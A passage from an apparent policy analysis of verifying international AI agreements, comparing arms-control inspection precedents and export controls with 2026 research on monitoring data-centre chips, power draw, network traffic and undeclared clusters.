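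The teams agree that bilateral agreements rely on the parties' own inspectors more often than agreements among more than two states do. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95 percent) use the parties' own inspectors. In agreements among more than two states the figure is 53 percent, and the rest use a body that the treaty created or an existing organisation. This is unsurprising, since reciprocal inspections are harder to arrange among a hundred governments than between two. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

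The difference is sharper for challenge inspections. Institutions run only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, but 9 of the 13 that allow challenge inspections. So about 43 percent of institutional mechanisms allow them, compared with about 5 percent of those in which the parties inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when relations are hostile. They may be right, but a few multilateral treaties probably account for several mechanisms each, so there are fewer independent cases than mechanisms. The data also count a challenge right that nobody has used the same as one in regular use.

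Chennery and colleagues recommend bilateral oversight between a government and an AI laboratory in the near term, while states prepare an international inspectorate. The recommendation for bilateral oversight doesn't follow from the data, because a government can fine or close a laboratory under its own law, which neither party to the INF Treaty could do to the other. The recommendation for an international inspectorate has better support, but the inspectorate would be expensive to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

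### A score for verification

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tries to measure whether governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. It scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the highest weights, at 2.0 each. Automatic triggers, which are events that set off an inspection the host can't delay or reject, have a weight of 1.5, as does coverage of the different phases of a weapon's life. The independence of inspectors and provisions for national technical means have lower weights.

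| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions. The most obvious is the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could kill millions but has no inspectors. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the weapons' danger does. The highest-scoring treaties were mostly made between Washington and Moscow when both had the means and the motive to demand a lot from each other.

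This broad conclusion is plausible, but the individual scores deserve little weight. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers enter any station on the continent at any time, and governments have used that right for decades, yet it scores below a convention with no inspections. Giving points for the number of mechanisms also favours START I over New START, which combined two inspections in one. Wan and colleagues chose the weights by judgment, and built a tool that lets users change them and see how the ranking changes. Their score measures what treaties provide for, not whether anyone detected or deterred a violation, so it cannot show that verification works best when it prioritises deep access and triggers, as they argue.

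### Why governments don't accuse

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 29 years since it took effect, even though the United States has repeatedly accused other members of breaking the treaty. OPCW investigators also concluded that Syria's air force used chemical weapons in 2017, more than three years after Syria joined.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments do not invoke challenge rights when a great power backs the suspect. This can't be the whole explanation, because a great power has at most one vote in the Executive Council and would need about 30 more to block the inspection. But it can retaliate against the accuser and obstruct any punishment afterwards, so the accuser would take a risk for a finding that might have no consequences.

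The procedure has other drawbacks for an accuser. Its request has to include all the appropriate information behind its concern, which may expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used its five days to hide the evidence, the suspect comes close to being cleared. The accuser may also face an inquiry into whether it abused the procedure, and a challenge to one of its own sites in return. A government that is 70 percent sure of a violation might therefore reasonably decide not to request an inspection.

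Governments also have easier options than challenge inspections. The International Peace Institute (2017) describes several routes to an OPCW investigation of alleged chemical weapons use, which can deploy in under 24 hours. The OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014, so no member had to request a challenge inspection. Challenge inspections therefore sometimes go unused for harmless reasons. The right to request one may also deter violations even if no one uses it, although it evidently didn't deter Syria.

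The IAEA's experience is probably the best evidence that changing the trigger for inspections changes how often inspectors look. Under its basic agreements, the IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" beyond the usual sites, but states understand such a request as an accusation. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access under the Additional Protocol is a more ordinary procedure, and Baker reports that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under it.

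For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in monitored computing should trigger an inspection without any state having to accuse another. Unless the monitoring were very accurate, this would create many false alarms. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 computing clusters and the monitoring wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones each month. That would lead to about 120 inspections a year, against New START's quota of 18 for each side. The parties would soon want to raise the threshold for an anomaly or let an official screen the alarms, and screening would make the decision to inspect partly political again.

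Under a sensible compromise, most anomalies would first lead to a simple step, such as a request for further records, and only those that remained unexplained would lead to a visit. The request should be automatic, and so should the visit if no adequate answer arrives by a set date. A state could also keep the right to demand an inspection, for cases where its intelligence services know something that the monitors don't.

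### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspections can also fail because a host that is obeying the rules may still have good reasons to refuse them. In 1963, Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their account, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's vulnerabilities, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden activities go on side by side.

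As a rough illustration of the trade-off, suppose access is scored from 0 to 100. If the inspecting state needs at least 40 to trust the agreement and the host can safely give up to 60, any level from 40 to 60 will work. If the host can safely give only 30, the two states cannot reach an agreement, even though both might prefer a verified limit to an arms race.

The INF Treaty was a relatively easy case because both governments were about to destroy the missiles whose locations they revealed, which made the disclosure less dangerous than it would normally be. Baker notes that they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles first and of the more important long-range ones later.

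The technology being controlled also affects how much access inspectors need. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider whether outsiders can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and how far it is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise from above and has no civilian business inside it. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley points out that this difficulty is only one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and that it also made the negotiators' disputes over export controls and biodefence harder to settle.

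Large computing clusters draw a great deal of power and need thousands of specialised chips, so a government has a good chance of finding them. It is much harder to tell from outside what they are doing, because the same chips can run medical research one week and military work the next. To check whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, usage records and network traffic. Daley warns that this information would also reveal how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power and which facilities support its national security work.

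### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In August 2026, Daley argued that better monitoring technology has two opposing effects. If analysts can detect a violation from less data, the host has to reveal less, but the same analysts can also extract more secrets from whatever the host does reveal. Someone who combines a series of harmless-looking compliance reports with data on power consumption, hiring and satellite images might work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The host also has to worry about what a future AI system could infer from the data that inspectors store today.

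Better analysis could reduce the access an inspector needs from 40 to 25 on the scale above, but also reduce the access the host can safely give from 60 to 30. The range of access acceptable to both would then shrink from 20 points to 5, even though monitoring had improved.

Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. A nervous host restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, and the more intrusive access makes the host even more nervous. If the opponents' demands raise the access needed from 25 to 35, no agreement is possible.

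Daley's argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the room for agreement will shrink in practice. That depends on which of the two limits falls faster, and Daley gives no measurements of either. The history of test bans is weak evidence against him, since better seismology made a comprehensive ban easier to verify. But seismographs record little about a country besides ground movement, while records of computer use contain far more. The room for agreement is therefore more likely to shrink for AI than it was for nuclear tests.

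All of this depends on Daley's assumption that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. If one of them believes that a lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, it has no reason to accept monitoring, however well the system protects its secrets.

### Managed access and filtered data

Managed access is the traditional way to protect a host's secrets during inspections. The chemical weapons rules let a host cover almost anything, as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' question in another way. The host can therefore safely give more access. The best example is the limit on chemical analysis, under which inspectors learn whether a forbidden chemical is present but nothing about the factory's legitimate products.

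This works because chemical inspectors only have to determine whether a substance is present. The precautions that hosts are allowed to take would need rewriting for AI, because a host that logged off its computers would hide the evidence inspectors need. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that AI inspectors would also have a harder task, because they would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. An international inspectorate would therefore do better to begin with rules it can check by counting, such as limits on chips or computing power, and leave judgments about capability to bodies with more access.

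Daley proposes a technical version of managed access, which he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The duplicate photographs taken under the INF Treaty met part of this requirement with 1980s technology. For AI, the equivalent might be a device that reports only whether a training run exceeded the threshold.

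No one yet knows whether this can be done against a hostile state. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, which is much easier than protecting a whole national system for years. He also accepts that a filter can't control what an intelligence service learns by combining the filter's output with other sources. Baker, who is more optimistic, argues that if researchers develop secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips, the remaining secrecy concerns will be no worse than those states accepted in nuclear arms control. Baker's conclusion depends on the invention Daley doubts, so the two disagree less than it appears.

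Governments could test this before they agree on any treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the comprehensive test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley suggests a much shorter version of this process for AI, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies would test candidate devices to see what they detect, how fast they detect it, and what information they leak. The tests should include an attacker who has the device's output, satellite images and a capable AI model to analyse them, because a host government will assume that its rival has all three.

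## Verifying AI training and deployment inside data centres

In 2026 researchers began testing devices that a treaty could use to monitor AI chips, mostly on one chip at a time. A treaty would have to cover whole data centres. Suppose one bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes, and a country declares a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts, and promises to use it only for inference.

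An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the cluster could reach the limit in about three days, using roughly 700,000 chip-hours. That is a tenth of the cluster's capacity in a month, but less than 1 percent of its capacity in a year. An operator that spread the training over a year could therefore break the rule while using more than 99 percent of the cluster's capacity as promised, so the verifier has to account for nearly every chip-hour.

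### Following the cluster through the checks

| Step | What it can show | What the verifier learns besides | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the chips | The most computing the site could do | The size, type and location of the cluster | Before the run |
| Declare the work | An account that the operator cannot change later | Little, if the operator sends only fingerprints of its data | Before and during |
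| Record power | Whether the chips behave as they would for the declared work | When and how hard the country uses its chips | During |
| Record network traffic | Which data crossed the site's boundary | The volume of traffic | During, with questions afterwards |
| Rerun samples | Whether the sampled work matches the declaration | Only a pass or fail, if the facility keeps its secrets | After each stretch of work |
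| Inspect an anomaly | Whether the equipment matches the register and the records | The site's layout and equipment, and possibly its code | During or after |

The register comes first because it sets the upper limit for everything else. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings, since few companies can make the chips and a developer may be able to spread a training run over many sites. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says in its *Summary* of their work that this could start almost immediately with current technology.

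In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests a confidential hardware report modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities send to the IAEA. It would list memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as chips. Networking equipment is worth listing because it affects how well the chips can train a model together. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such reports.

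Chips could also report their rough location without a site visit. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its reply would show the farthest it could be from each server. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and a well-resourced state might extract the key and use it to imitate the chip from somewhere else.

The operator then declares which model the chips are running, with what code and data, and for how long. It can withhold the details and send only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from them that would no longer match if anyone changed them. If the verifier later asks about a particular hour, the operator has to produce details that match the hash it sent at the time. A hash can't show that the original declaration was true, so the verifier also needs evidence from the chips themselves.

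### What a power meter can and cannot tell

AI chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine such counters once a second without seeing any code, weights or training data. Their classifier was about 98 percent accurate on average, but only 43 percent accurate on the hardest disguised workload. More fundamentally, the operator controls the software that reads the counters, and could replay readings recorded during permitted work while the chips do something else.

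Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because it repeatedly updates the model's weights, which inference never does.

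They also disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three but not on that one. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent, but they wrote it with that disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent, which is itself a useful deterrent.

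A verifier can't foresee every way to disguise prohibited work, so it may do better to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of compliant work.

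The results are impressive, but they come from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on reference recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. If the verifier leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But an operator who corrupts the recordings can cause the monitor to miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Running some known training as a test exposes some of these silent failures, but not all.

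A cluster of 10,000 chips would also produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, at one every 8.8 hours per chip. The verifier could ignore most of them by acting only when many chips raise an alarm together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. But a legitimate software update might also change the behaviour of thousands of chips at the same time, so the operator would have to declare updates in advance.

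A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler to install and guard than 10,000 probes. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following that rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using a meter that took only two readings a second. Only one of the eight hiding tactics tested defeated the method. The strongest form of that tactic went unnoticed in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, the tactic required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the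 same result.

That cost could discourage cheating even when detection is uncertain. However, the study simulated all its power data because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

### How much work could be hidden

It is easier to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing than to measure how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask how much undeclared computing a trusted power meter would fail to rule out. The amount of computing is hard to infer from power draw because the energy each operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

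Leaving aside the energy used for cooling and idle equipment, the hidden work can be as large as

hidden share = *u* × (*a* − *b*) / *c*

where *u* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up, *a* and *b* are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy cost of a hidden one. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine, a declared operation costs between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one costs at least 0.8. The operator could then hide work worth 25 percent of the machine's capacity. If the verifier could narrow the cost of declared work to between 0.98 and 1.02, the hidden share would fall to 2.5 percent.

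On real Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116 percent of capacity. The limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. An operator might never reach this limit, but the researchers found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of the quantity of work. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions.

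Even 5.9 percent may be too much. If the same figure applied to the 10,000-chip cluster, the operator could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations within that margin in about 20 days. The agreement would then need a higher limit, better measurements or other evidence that the spare capacity was idle.

### Checking the traffic and rerunning the work

A cheat gains little from training a model if neither the model nor its results can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. It would send the verifier a hash of everything that passed through, and the operator would have to keep the original data. The verifier could later pick some hashes and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility rather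 than to the verifier's staff.

Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the device sends to the verifier, so neither government would have to trust a processor the other had built. This would address part of Daley's demand that hosts be able to check what inspectors collect.

Few spot checks are needed, however much traffic there is. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding one. The gateway is still only a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the monitored links, but it would not stop the run, and guards would still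 have to search for other ways out.

Another approach is to limit the traffic rather than record it. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 to a group, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry answers to users, but not the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. This limit works during training and requires no access to code. It depends on developers not finding ways to train with much less communication, which many are trying to do for commercial reasons.

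To confirm that the declared work took place, the verifier has to repeat some of it. The operator divides its work into blocks and sends a hash of the start and end of each one. The verifier chooses blocks at random, and a facility that both sides trust runs them again. The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), designed for customers of commercial AI services, therefore uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the records, and accepts a small numerical difference when it checks the computation.

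A successful rerun shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that it was the only work the chips did. The operator could run every declared block as reported and train a forbidden model when the chips would otherwise be idle. The verifier therefore also needs the power readings, to put an upper limit on how much time was left for other work. Rerunning helps the verifier interpret those readings because it also shows how much energy the declared work should have used.

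Suppose the cluster used 8 percent more energy last week than its declared work can explain. The verifier would first ask for more blocks from the hours in question. If these didn't explain the extra energy, inspectors would compare the chips and cables with the register and look for tampering. The operator could delete data before the inspectors arrived, so the scheme works best when the evidence is already outside the operator's control. Weekly reruns would be frequent enough to expose a long training run before it finished.

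### Four designs and how ready they are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these tools with evidence from people. They propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers a wider range of agreements, including deals to share chips or knowledge and to prepare for emergencies.

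| Design | Rules it covers | What could start soon | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | The location of chips, limits on large training runs, and genuine model tests | Physical inspections and cameras | Most of the technical methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code for work that uses thousands of chips for months | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Chip features and external devices that a determined state could not get around |
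| Harack and colleagues | Five families of agreements, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI | Joint projects, and some transfers of chips and knowledge | Rules on computing in data centres |
| Scher and colleagues | A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and restrictions on research | Inspectors with permanent access, who can have chips switched off | Chip features that would allow fewer inspections |

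Baker and colleagues make a good case for using several layers, but the layers are less independent than they look. Analysing data from both network taps and power sensors is likely to require a trusted computing facility, so a government that compromised the facility might defeat both. Three independent layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss one in eight, but if the same flaw affects all three, they may still miss close to half. The layers that rely on people don't share this technical weakness, but nobody knows how well they would work in a state that severely punishes informants.

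Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even under four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too.

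Harack and colleagues are optimistic because their scheme uses equipment outside the chips. New security features could take several years to design, produce and install in enough chips to matter, and a rival government could hardly check a finished chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think external devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. The estimate for the gateway suggests that this is realistic for a first prototype, but it seems much too short for a device that has to withstand a hostile intelligence service. The scheme also needs a neutral data centre that both governments trust, and Harack and colleagues say researchers have yet to draw up a roadmap for one.

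Scher and Thiergart also discuss the confidential computing features that some leading chips already have, which let a chip run agreed code on data that neither side can see. Governments could start using these sooner than new chip features, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies least on new technology. The United States and China would lead it, and it would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval beforehand and monitoring while they ran. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. If inspectors could not confirm how chips were being used, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would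 keep checking that they stayed off.

Switching chips off is probably the best answer to the technical problems above, because it is far easier to confirm that a chip is idle than to work out what it is doing. But it is expensive for the host, which would lose the use of chips whenever a doubt went unresolved, and a rival could benefit from raising doubts. The treaty's limits are also severe. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already available to the public, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

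The 2026 experiments have made external power sensors more credible than they were when these designs appeared. But the two main hardware tests of training detection each used a single H200, the building-level test used simulated data, and the gateway has been designed but not built. If governments needed to verify an agreement next year, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, informants and the off switch.

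### Confirming which model is running

Suppose the agreement allows the cluster to run one particular model that has passed a safety test. The verifier has to know that the operator is running this model and not a more dangerous one. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only approved code and protects the data it uses. The operator would later have to show that the deployed code and weights match the ones tested, which would catch an operator who had submitted a weaker model for the test.

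*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check individual answers. The operator first commits to the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then commits to all the intermediate values the model computed. The verifier asks to see some of these values and checks whether they fit together as the committed weights require. The network's design must be public, but most of the weights can stay secret.

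Such a proof covers only the answers that the verifier knows about. An operator could prove that 1,000 answers came from the approved model while running another model for a military customer on other chips. The verifier therefore needs a complete account of the chips, as it does for training. It also has to know that no copy of the weights has left the building, because a stolen or exported copy could run without any monitoring. MIRI argues that tracking every copy of a deployed model may be possible if developers can keep the weights secure in a small number of data centres. It isn't possible for models whose weights anyone can download.

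Finding out what people use a model for is harder still. Power readings may distinguish inference from training, but they will look much the same for a chemistry lesson as for advice on making a nerve agent, so a verifier would have to examine the requests and answers. A secure facility could run an agreed classifier over a sample of the gateway's records and report only how many requests fell into each category, such as software, medicine or weapons design.

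Random sampling works much better for common uses than for rare ones. If an operator secretly gave a tenth of its capacity to a forbidden military project, a few dozen samples would almost certainly include some of that work. If one request in a million came from somebody planning an attack, 3,200 samples would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Treaties could therefore limit broad classes of use, but they would have to leave the search for individual criminals to companies' filters, which can examine every request. Weapons that carry their own AI systems are harder to verify, because they move and armies keep them secret. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of such weapons even after five years of work.

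### Why a verified model may still be dangerous

A verifier could confirm every detail of a training run and still not know whether the model was dangerous. The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can use the same amount of computing to train a model on novels or on virology papers. Baker and colleagues say of their own work that confirming a model stayed below a limit, or scored below a certain level on a test, doesn't show that the rule itself prevents the harm governments care about.

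A trusted execution environment can prove that the right test was run on the right model, but not that the test would have revealed a dangerous ability. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Scher and Thiergart therefore use computing limits as a stand-in for the rule they would prefer, which would allow only development backed by a convincing safety argument. They find that the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to make such a rule easy to verify.

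Rules that inspectors can check by counting therefore need a large margin of safety, and will also stop some harmless models.

### Clusters that nobody has declared

Everything so far applies to clusters the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a computing limit into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, ensuring new chips enter monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to chips already monitored. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

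Small data centres are hard to detect mainly because they look like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building of its size. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

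Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to plausibly examine one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

Public information leaves a large gap even for big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities housing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so the other 85 percent aren't necessarily hidden. It was also able to trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for 100 clusters of the size in our example.

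The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has more than 600 times as many chips as the draft treaty's limit of 16. By the same arithmetic as before, a single group of 16 chips would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ operations, so it is not an urgent danger. A hundred such groups working together efficiently would need less than three weeks. Those enforcing the treaty would therefore have to find small sites mainly through sales records, informants and intelligence agencies, but these sources also become less useful as a site gets smaller and employs fewer people.

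The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain. It comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably too optimistic about the chips already under monitoring. They argue that a lower limit doesn't in itself weaken this part of the system, because inspectors monitor every chip individually. That would be true if the monitoring were exact. But if an operator can hide 5.9 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster's capacity, a forbidden run of 10²⁷ operations (the limit in two of the eight proposals) would take more than 50 years on the hidden capacity, while a run of 10²⁴ would take about 20 days. The same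 measurement error matters much more under a lower limit, so falling limits make known clusters harder to verify as well. Their fallback is to cut the power to the whole site, which would stop the forbidden run but also all the permitted work there.

This analysis gives governments a strong reason to start by tracking new chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment needed to produce them, so inspectors have fewer places to watch here than in any other part of the problem. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the verifier would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Each year without tracking adds to that stock, while better training methods reduce the number of hidden chips a violator needs.

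## How treaties and export controls check transfers

A rule requiring every new chip to go to a monitored site regulates transfers. Governments have decades of experience with such rules for chemicals, nuclear equipment and weapons. Depending on the rule, officials examine a sale before the goods leave, approve years of trade at once, or read reports and visit buyers afterwards.

### Thirty days' notice

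The mildest check before a transfer is a requirement to give notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has this requirement for Schedule 1 chemicals, which the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes as substances that have been, or could easily be, used as chemical weapons and have few if any peaceful uses. A member may send them only to another member, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. Within 90 days of the end of each year, they must also declare the quantity, recipient and purpose of each transfer made that year.

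These rules give the OPCW two governments' accounts of the same shipment, but no power to refuse a transfer. If one government declares that it sent 100 grams and the other that it received 80, someone has to explain the missing 20. The notices also help the OPCW check that no country holds more than one tonne of these chemicals in total.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to give 30 days' notice before transferring Schedule 1 chemicals, but that was too long for at least one of them, saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in tiny amounts in diagnostic tests. Governments can now give notice as late as the moment of transfer for saxitoxin shipments of 5 milligrams or less. For other Schedule 1 chemicals, American exporters have to tell their own government 45 days ahead, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of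 the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. That leaves officials about two weeks to pass the notice on before the 30-day deadline.

A government can report only what its companies tell it. The OPCW (2024) found that 135 of its members, or 70 percent, had laws that fully covered the reporting of Schedule 1 transfers. Many of the others probably have no such trade, but a smuggler would look for a country with gaps in its reporting laws.

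Members also restrict trade with countries outside the convention. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that members may no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Before selling non-members the more widely used Schedule 3 chemicals, they must obtain an end-use certificate, a written promise about how the buyer will use them. These restrictions give a country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

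### Safeguards as a condition of supply

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to supply only countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material bought elsewhere or produced at home.

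This is a lot to ask in return for one reactor, and it saves the supplier from running its own inspection service. The equivalent for AI would be to sell advanced chips only to countries that let inspectors monitor all their large clusters. Such a condition works only while all the suppliers insist on it and the buyer can't buy elsewhere. In 2008 the group exempted India from its own rule, largely because the United States wanted to sell to India.

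### Approving one purchase at a time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited the country's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, went further and required checks on individual purchases. Other countries needed the UN Security Council's approval before selling Iran most nuclear goods and listed dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, sets out the procedure.

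The exporter's government sent the Council a description of the item, the buyer and the place of use, with an end-use certificate signed by an Iranian ministry or Iran's atomic energy organisation. A working group of the deal's members, including Iran, had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension. If it recommended refusal, two members could refer the case within five working days to a higher body, which had ten working days to decide. The Council then had five working days to act. The whole process could take up to 50 working days.

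The working group approved sales by consensus, so any member could block one. Blocking a sale leaves the goods with the supplier, so it does much less damage than blocking an inspection, which protects the suspect.

Governments had submitted 52 proposals by December 2024, according to the *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024), written by the diplomat who oversaw the arrangement for the Council. The Council approved 37 and rejected 5, and the governments withdrew the other 10. The process took 50 calendar days on average, close to the limit for an undisputed proposal with the extension, so reviewers apparently used the extension often.

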